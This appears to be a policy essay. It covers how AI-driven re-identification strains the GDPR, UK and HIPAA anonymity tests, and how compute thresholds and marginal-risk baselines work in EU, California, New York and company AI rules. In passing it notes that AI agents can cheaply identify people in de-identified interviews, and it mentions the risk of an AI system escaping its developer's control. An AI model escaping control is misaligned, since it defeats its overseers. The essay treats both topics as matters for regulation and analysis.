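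Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, agreed. A lower court annulled that decision because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte itself could identify anyone. Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* links this approach to *Breyer*. In September 2025 the EU's highest court set aside the lower court's judgment (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). It accepted that pseudonymised data may be anonymous for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify the people concerned. But the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them who would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

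Better inference will affect some recipients of data much more than others. If only a random code points to a person, a better model can't identify them without the key. But a free-text comment may mention a village, an inheritance and a lawsuit, and an AI agent could search for someone who fits. Recipients of such text will find it harder to argue that it is anonymous for them. Similarly, the EDPB's rule of thumb is that detailed records about individuals are the most vulnerable, and averages over many people are much less so.

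### The attempt to change the definition

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package of November 2025 would also have added a version of this relative test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not have counted as personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person, even if a later recipient could.

That last part went further than the case law. On the EDPB's reading of *SRB*, if an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the people in it, the data is personal for both the organisation and the recipient. Under the Commission's version, a broker without the means to identify anyone could have argued that the GDPR did not apply to its sale of detailed records, even if the buyer had an AI agent capable of identifying people from them.

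The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). National governments removed the new definition from their draft in February 2026, according to *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (IAPP, 2026). Marina Kaljurand, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, also opposed amending the existing definition (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*).

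Part of the idea remained in a narrower form. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes a September draft under which pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the individual. The position governments adopted on 21 October keeps the general definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Parliament had not yet agreed its own position. On 19 November, a coalition was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

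### An imagined intruder and a list of identifiers

The UK's privacy regulator suggests that organisations test whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone in their data. This imaginary person is reasonably competent but starts with no prior knowledge and has no specialist skills such as hacking. They can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may ask people for information, but do not commit burglary.

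This test assumes that the intruder is motivated, so an organisation cannot argue that nobody would care to identify the people in its data. The result depends on what a competent amateur can do. A method that needs a purpose-built program may be beyond the intruder for years, until a consumer product offers it. This has probably happened with identifying people from their interviews. Besides his automated attack, Li typed requests into ordinary chatbots with web search and found this similarly successful.

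US health privacy law offers two ways to de-identify data, based on very different standards. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to most hospitals and doctors, to health insurers and to their contractors. These organisations can share health data freely once they have de-identified it. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical.

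The first route is to remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, full-face photographs, most place details smaller than a state, and all dates about the patient except the year. The holder must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains. A hospital can follow the list without hiring a statistician, but the list does not get longer when models improve, and a patient's job, hobby and account of an accident can all stay in the data.

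Two parts of this route allow some adjustment. The first is the last item on the list, which covers any other unique identifying characteristic. Guidance from the US health department gives the example of a patient described as the current president of a state university. But this item is aimed at a single revealing detail, and agents usually combine several ordinary ones. The second is the test of actual knowledge. Under the same guidance, knowing about studies of re-identification does not by itself count as actual knowledge, so a hospital could read Li's paper and still rely on the list.

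The second route requires a qualified expert to find that the risk of identification is "very small", given who will receive the data and what other information they can reasonably obtain. This finding should become harder to make as inference improves. But the rule sets no numerical limit, the data holder chooses the expert, and a finding does not have to expire. Some experts limit their findings to a fixed period anyway because they expect technology to change.

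### One set of transcripts under four tests

Suppose a hospital interviews 100 patients about living with a chronic illness. In 2020 it removes the 18 types of identifier listed in HIPAA and publishes the transcripts as anonymous. The transcripts still include what the patients said about their work, their families and how they fell ill.

In 2020, a skilled investigator needs ten hours per transcript at $50 an hour and can identify five of the patients. The whole job costs $50,000, or $10,000 per name. In 2026, an agent identifies the same five at 50 cents per transcript, about the most that Li paid. The job now costs $50, or $10 per name, plus the time to check the matches. (The hospital, the hours and the success rate are invented.)

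| Test | At release in 2020 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: means reasonably likely to be used | Probably anonymous | Personal data |
| UK: motivated intruder | Arguably anonymous | Identifiable |
| HIPAA: 18 identifiers | De-identified | Still de-identified |
| HIPAA: expert finding | Could pass | A new expert should refuse |

Even the 2020 result under the GDPR is open to dispute. Spending $10,000 to learn a stranger's illness is disproportionate for nearly everyone, but perhaps not for an insurer contesting a large claim. Recital 26 also refers to technological developments, which the EDPB takes to mean reasonably foreseeable ones. The attack on Netflix ratings dates from 2008, so the hospital knew or should have known that such methods would improve. It is much less clear that the hospital should have foreseen agents that read interviews and search the web for 50 cents.

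By 2026 the GDPR covers more than the five transcripts. The EDPB would treat the whole set as personal data unless the hospital handles the identifiable records separately, which is difficult if it does not know which records are identifiable.

Under the motivated intruder test, it was less clear in 2020 whether a transcript was identifiable, because a determined amateur could spend ten hours on it but might lack an investigator's skill. By 2026, an amateur with a chatbot can identify the person.

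Under the list route, the hospital can keep sharing the transcripts unless it learns that a particular patient is identifiable. It would probably learn this if a researcher sent it the five names. An expert in 2026 could hardly call the risk "very small" when spending 50 cents gives a one in 20 chance of identifying a patient. But the rule does not automatically withdraw the 2020 finding. According to the health department's guidance, when a time-limited finding expires, the holder needs an expert to review future releases, but the expiry does not imply that data already released is no longer adequately protected.

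### Legal reach without protection

When the transcripts become personal data under the GDPR, the five patients gain rights, but the transcripts remain public. The hospital can remove the file from its website, though it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. Within a day of Anthropic releasing its interviews, Li asked the company to take them down, at least temporarily, and to obtain fresh consent. Anthropic clarified the consent terms in the dataset's description and had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

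Data can also become easier to link to a person even if the models don't improve. Li did not count one strong match because the project described in the interview was probably still under review at a journal. Once the paper is published, anyone may be able to complete the match.

Everyone who kept a copy of the hospital's file may now hold personal data, even if they have done nothing new. The EDPB writes that these holders are accountable for what they do with the data, but it describes periodic reassessment only as good practice. Organisations that judged their data anonymous under its predecessor's 2014 guidance don't have to repeat the assessment. They have little incentive to do so, because if they learn anything new, it will probably be that they have expensive new duties.

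A holder that wants to tell the patients they are identifiable would first have to identify them. The GDPR does not require holders to identify people just to comply with it, so the patients may never learn that they have gained rights.

Regulators do sometimes act. Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over data that was wrongly treated as anonymous. Regulators would find it much harder to track down every researcher with an old data file on a laptop.

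The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova anticipated a broader version of this problem in a 2018 article, *The Law of Everything*. EU law treats information as personal if it relates to an identifiable person through its content, purpose or effect. As sensors and analysis spread, she argued, almost any information could meet that description. One of her examples is a nightlife street in Eindhoven where sensors record conditions such as the weather to help predict and influence how visitors behave. Because the GDPR attaches demanding duties to all personal data, it would become impossible to follow or enforce if it covered nearly everything.

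Some data would still fall outside the law. In the EDPB's draft, "Green is a popular colour" does not become personal data just because someone infers from it that Connor likes green. Similarly, a bank may learn from old loan records that people with certain characteristics often default, and use this to make a prediction about a new customer. The prediction is personal data about that customer, but the old records are not. The relative test in *SRB* excludes more data. These limits weaken the claim that everything will be personal data, but they do little to help a regulator that already has more data holders to supervise than it can inspect.

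Critics also disagree about the remedy. The Commission wanted a narrower definition of personal data, but Truth on the Market argues that this would achieve little without institutional reform, because the authorities that have applied the GDPR so expansively would limit any new exemption. A narrower definition would also remove people's rights over the data it excludes, just as it becomes easier to identify people from that data.

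Purtova wanted lawmakers eventually to stop distinguishing personal from other data, rather than narrow the definition, and to scale the duties so that harmless uses carry light ones. The GDPR already scales duties to some extent. For instance, it requires a formal impact assessment only for high-risk uses. Scaling would let regulators concentrate on the worst cases, but somebody would still have to judge how risky each use is, and a use that looks harmless with today's models may not be harmless with next year's.

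## AI rules triggered by training compute

The GDPR's test for identifiable data contains no number, but several newer laws on AI models set a compute threshold and place duties on the developer of any model trained with more computation than that. The threshold is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The threshold is fixed, but what a developer can achieve with that much computation changes from year to year.

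### Why legislators count operations

Legislators who worry about AI mostly want to regulate models that could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. It is hard to write that into a statute as a test, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it exists, and experts disagree about how to test it afterwards. But before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use. More computation generally makes a model more capable, and it costs enough that a high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on the industry is small.

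*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Most risks vary continuously, but a threshold treats a model just above it quite differently from one just below.

The usual estimate for training a typical language model is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission (2025) accepts estimates based on a model's design, like this one, or on the hardware used to train it.

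### The current thresholds

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | State legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's | State legislature |

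In the EU, training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that it poses "systemic risk". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer can contest this presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model as capable as those above it.

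The European Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, the law requires a change "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The threshold was still 10²⁵ on 27 July 2026, after legislators had amended other parts of the Act. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

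California's law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It reserves its most demanding duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, but it cannot update them itself, according to a California Legislature analysis.

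New York's law takes effect the same day. Its original version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computation, but the final version uses California's criteria for covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment, signed in March 2026, also defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) adds that a new state office will be able to make rules under the law.

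### Ordinary models above the line

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, a developer that uses a tenth as much computation as the leaders reaches any given level about 17 months after they do. A threshold that only the leaders exceed this year will therefore soon cover their smaller competitors, whose models may be unremarkable by then.

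Training a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer especially expensive. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic puts the cost of a training run at about $4 million. The run used about five times as much computation as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, which comes to roughly 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $25 million, not counting staff and failed experiments.

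Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

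### Dangerous capabilities below the line

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today to acquire some dangerous capability, and the requirement halves every eight months. After three years, or 4.5 halvings, the requirement falls by a factor of about 22.6, to 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could then train a model with that capability without reaching California's threshold or even the EU's.

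The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months for the halving time. It covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever works.

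More recent estimates mostly show a faster decline in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that it falls about sixfold a year, or ninefold by another method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for all stages of training together, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

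| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after three years, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 2.8-fold (halving every 8 months) | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 27 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | 12 months |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

Compounded over three years, the slowest and fastest rates in the table give results that differ by a factor of more than 15,000. A legislator setting a threshold now for use in 2029 would have very little basis for choosing one.

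Epoch AI finds the high rates hard to explain. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly gain would make it about a million times more efficient, yet the two models' designs are not that different. Better training data probably accounts for some of the gain. Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025 for *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain is 44-fold in six years, or only about 1.9-fold a year. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of California's threshold.

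Some improvements may help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern design with an older one. According to Epoch AI, the modern design was 6 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, developers with small budgets gain less than the averages suggest, and dangerous capabilities take longer to fall below a legal threshold. But the evidence comes from small experiments, and Magic's result points the other way. Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. It used roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about one-sixtieth of the EU's threshold.

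OpenAI's data suggest that past rates may be a poor guide to future ones. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses 13 OpenAI models for the evaluation group METR. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

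A developer can lower loss by using more computation or by using it more efficiently, so the speed-up does not translate directly into a new halving time. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, attributes most of the speed-up to two years of delayed research and unused computing power producing results at the same time. If so, the pace could soon slow again. If OpenAI has instead found a lasting way to improve efficiency faster, a halving time estimated from models of 2012 to 2023 is much too long.

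Larger training runs are a reason to raise a compute threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. To keep covering only the leading models, the EU would have to raise its threshold fivefold a year, from 10²⁵ to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP after three years. To keep covering the same capability, it would have to lower the threshold to 10²² FLOP over the same period, at Epoch AI's best-guess rate, and would then regulate a great many harmless models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favours a rising threshold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments would have to lower the threshold once developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute. A fixed threshold would serve neither aim, and the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that it will miss efficient new models while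 still covering old, inefficient ones.

### Distillation and the computation users pay for

A developer can also save computation by distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier language model's capabilities for about 3% of the computation. At that ratio, a developer could copy most of what a 10²⁶ FLOP model can do for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DistilBERT is old and very small, so the ratio for today's models may be quite different.

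The EU counts the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data toward a model's training compute, but apparently not the computation another company used to train the larger model that generated the data. New York's legislature originally defined frontier models to include models distilled from a frontier model if the process cost more than $5 million. New York then adopted California's definition, which does not mention distillation.

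The thresholds also leave out the computation that customers use to run a finished model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally do better when they can work for longer. A customer who runs a thousand copies for a week may get results that the developer never saw in testing, but the law classifies the model the same way however much computation customers use. Barnett points out that if dangerous results take a great deal of computation, people may be able to get them only on large computer clusters, which governments could monitor more easily than small ones.

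Regulators also have to rely on the developer's own figure for training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the US has an independent technical way to verify how much computation a developer used, or whether it split one training run into several to stay below the threshold.

### Limits on computer exports

The United States has used a numerical limit on computing before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of fast computers according to their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials defined a supercomputer as a machine of at least 195 MTOPS in 1991 and raised the figure to 1,500 in 1994. In 1995 President Clinton divided the world into four groups of countries with different limits. For civilian buyers in the group that included China and Russia, exporters needed a licence above these speeds:

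| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, but it didn't change for the first 45 months. If computer speed doubled every 18 months, computers became five to six times as fast in that time. Military buyers faced a lower limit, at first 2,000 MTOPS. By 1999 the controls covered a desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, and Apple used this in a television advert. A 1997 law also slowed some increases by making them wait 180 days for Congress to review them. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

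Raising the limit freed ordinary computers from the export controls, but buyers could still get restricted levels of performance by linking many slower, unrestricted machines. For that reason, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective in December 2000. It also considered MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), the unit used to set the limit, an outdated measure.

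Officials had revised the limit repeatedly for more than a decade when the Commerce Department replaced the measure itself in April 2006. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts high-precision floating-point operations and gives the vector processors typical of specialised supercomputers three times the weight of other processors. The department set the new limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of weighted operations per second).

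Export officials had an easier job in some ways. They could calculate a computer's theoretical speed from its specifications, whereas only the developer knows how much computation a training run used. Computers also improved more slowly than AI training runs have grown, since training compute that grows fivefold a year doubles about every five months.

### Compute as a first filter

The best-known critique of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker, then a research leader at the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model seven months older with more than 20 times as many parameters. Falcon used only about five times as much training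 compute, by the formula above, because it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on 15 trillion. Hooker recommends thresholds that change with the models released each year, combined with other indicators of risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that it is an imperfect measure of risk and would use it only to decide which models need further scrutiny. Tests of the model would then help determine what precautions the developer must take. Compute suits this limited role because a developer can calculate it before training and cannot easily reduce it without making the model less capable.

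The defence of compute thresholds as a first filter is stronger for harmless models caught by mistake than for dangerous models missed. A closer review can release a harmless model, at some burden to the developer, but nobody reviews a model that the filter misses. Growth in training runs therefore mostly adds unnecessary reviews, while gains in efficiency undermine the filter because they can let dangerous models through. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's law gives regulators no such power, so a developer there can avoid the law altogether by training efficiently.

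Evidence since 2024 suggests that training compute is a weaker guide to capability than it once seemed. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. This objection is weaker against the current EU and California laws, which also count later stages of training, than against a rule that counts only pretraining. But even a total that includes those stages doesn't measure how well a developer used the compute.

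OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. Loss falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain, even if it uses no extra computation, so it captures some progress that a compute threshold misses. A METR researcher quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers loss much better than compute alone for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

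Loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely, an objection that Anthropic's chief science officer raises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). A limit on loss would therefore encourage developers to seek gains through reinforcement learning. Developers could also manipulate their models' loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z, and so has infinite loss on any text containing one. They expect auditors to catch such a blatant trick, but are less sure about subtler changes to what a model learns to predict. They still support the proposal, but would prefer it to also restrict the stockpiling of unused algorithmic improvements, which a developer could apply all at once if it broke the limit.

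## AI rules that compare a model with existing tools or with its present limits

A compute threshold covers a model whether or not the model can do anything dangerous. Other AI rules measure the danger a model adds to a baseline, usually what people could already do without the model. This added danger is called marginal risk. Suppose a chatbot explains how a virus enters a human cell. Someone planning an attack might want to know this, but they could already find it in a textbook or through a search engine. The chatbot adds almost nothing, so a rule based on marginal risk would not restrict the answer.

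### Why regulators and companies compare

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out an early version of the method. Researchers had linked open-weight models to many dangers, including biological weapons, hacking, voice-cloning scams, phishing and disinformation, all of which predate these models. An analyst first establishes how much of the harm happens without open models and how well existing defences work, then looks for evidence that open models make it worse. For example, criminals sent phishing emails long before language models could write them, and email filters can block such messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

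*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends the same approach to legislators, using search engines as the comparison. It defines the baseline as the level of risk that "society is accustomed to" from earlier technologies. This baseline resembles the expectations of privacy in *Katz*. If people get used to more risk, a rule that uses it allows more risk.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the research group GovAI, calls marginal risk a generally sensible measure. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has good data on their absolute risk, but people can often tell whether a new tool makes an attack easier. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be no more dangerous than existing ones.

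*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) quantifies the comparison by first estimating each part of an attack scenario without language models, from historical rates and past cases, and then estimating what language models change. This works less well for the risk of an AI system escaping its developer's control, because that risk does not exist without AI and so has no baseline.

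### How small increases add up

Suppose a rule lets a developer release any model that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk, and that the existing risk includes whatever the last release added. After ten releases that each add 5%, the risk is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times what it was at the start. It has risen by 63% and nobody has broken the rule. After fifteen releases it has more than doubled. If the rule had instead fixed the baseline at the start, the second release would have broken it, since two increases of 5% make 10.25%. (The 5% is invented, and no real estimate of marginal risk is precise enough to distinguish 4% from 6%.)

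*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the same distinction between a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, and one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently specify which they use. The choice can decide the outcome of an assessment, because a model that adds a lot of risk compared with a search engine may add very little compared with a chatbot released a month earlier.

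Open-weight models raise the second kind of baseline quickly, and their developers cannot withdraw them once people have downloaded them. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. For hacking and other cybersecurity work, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October.

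A company might release a model with new hacking abilities in January, with strict safeguards. If the gap stays the same, anyone could download a model with similar abilities by August. The company could then argue that its safeguards no longer prevent anything, even though neither its model nor the damage a hacker could do with it has changed. Raschka's three-month figure comes from general benchmark scores, so it can't be used to tell when a particular dangerous ability will become available. The lag in biology may also be different.

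A developer's marginal risk can also look small because other developers are dangerous. In a LessWrong thread, *marginal risk is bs*, one contributor reasons that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reply gives the example of three developers who each independently have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, compared with 96% for two developers. The third therefore adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total, although its model is as dangerous as the others. If the other two became safe, the third developer's marginal risk would rise to 80 points without any change to its model.

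### The baselines in current rules

Four texts use different kinds of baseline: California's SB 53, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The two company documents are voluntary. In the table, a fixed baseline refers to a particular date. A moving baseline depends on another model or its safeguards, so it can become stricter or looser. A rising baseline depends on what is public or on the best current methods, and rarely falls.

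| Rule | Baseline | Type |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, information exclusion | What is public outside foundation models | Rising |
| OpenAI, biology threshold | Tools available in 2021 | Fixed |
| OpenAI, adjustment clause | A rival's safeguards | Moving |
| Anthropic, novel weapons threshold | The best AI models of 2023 | Fixed |
| Anthropic, marginal risk analysis | The risks of other developers' models | Moving |
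| EU code, similarly safe models | An earlier model accepted as safe | Moving |
| EU code, security exemption | The best open-weight model | Rising |
| EU code, evaluation methods | The state of the art | Rising |

SB 53 requires large developers to plan for "catastrophic risk", but excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, such as the one behind a chatbot. A developer therefore cannot use the exclusion just because a rival's model provides the same information. But people post chatbots' answers online, and a developer could argue that the website is then the source. The exclusion would still cover more information as AI use grows, though more slowly than if models themselves counted as sources.

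The exclusion also revives the problem of practical obscurity. Suppose a model combines facts from 200 obscure papers into one clear set of instructions. Each fact was public, but hardly anybody would have found them all. The words "in substantially similar form" give a regulator some reason to say that the compilation was not public. The regulator can make the same argument about advice on a user's own failed experiment, which no one has published.

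OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide which models need safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives meaningful help compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT did not exist then, so a new model can still reach the threshold even if other chatbots are just as helpful. The threshold for AI research is set relative to what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024.

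How strong the safeguards must be, however, can depend on what rivals do. If a rival releases a model of "High" capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, share supporting information and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition is easy to meet if the rival's model is open-weight, because users can remove its protections. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework remained the foundation of its approach and published a separate document to meet its duties in California and the EU.

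Competitors have become more important in Anthropic's policy over time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own.

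The current version, in force since 8 July 2026, makes it harder to use marginal arguments without disclosure. If Anthropic relies on one to justify going ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high, it has to publish how its models and protections compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk others have already created. The baseline can also rise. If all competitors with highly capable models can show strong evidence of safety, Anthropic commits to match or exceed them, and to delay its own models until it can.

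Anthropic's threshold for automated research uses past AI progress as a baseline. One way its models can cross the threshold is if AI progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithms together used to improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement in a year, or two years' progress in one.

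In July Anthropic added that a constant rate of progress would not meet its threshold for automated research, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find, so that human researchers alone would now progress at half the old pace. AI that doubled their pace would only restore the old rate, and the threshold would not be reached even though AI was contributing as much as the humans. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may just continue. That is coherent, but it means a company can come to depend heavily on AI for its research without reaching the threshold.

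The EU code contains both the loosest and the most carefully limited comparisons of the four texts. A developer can skip some duties, such as bringing in independent evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The reference model must either predate the code or have gone through the full risk assessment. A model that skipped duties this way presumably cannot become the next reference, which would prevent a chain in which ten small increases add up to 63%.

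The code's security commitment has no such limit. It does not require developers to protect a model's weights from theft if anybody can download a more capable model. This is logical, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But if open-weight models stay three months behind the leading models, the requirement could stop applying to a leading model about three months after its release. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether developers may also compare themselves with competitors when they choose safety measures rather than security measures.

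By contrast, the code's references to the state of the art increase developers' duties as testing improves, because developers must evaluate models with methods that are at least state of the art. A rising baseline weakens a rule that compares a model with the danger that already exists, but it strengthens a rule like this one, where the baseline sets how much care a developer must take.

### The case for a baseline that moves

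A fixed baseline goes out of date as the tools available to everyone improve. By 2031, for example, anyone might be able to download a model that gives a novice as much help with chemistry as the best models of 2026. A rule that compares models with the tools of 2021 would then classify every serious chatbot on the market as dangerous and require its developer to filter its answers. An attacker would use the free model instead, so the filters would mainly affect people like nurses asking about poisoning and farmers asking about pesticides. Without some comparison with the tools already available, the rule would restrict models that add no danger and take up effort that could have gone into protections that work.

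Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic's earlier policy promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models whatever other companies did. The company now considers that promise unworkable for a danger that depends on many developers.

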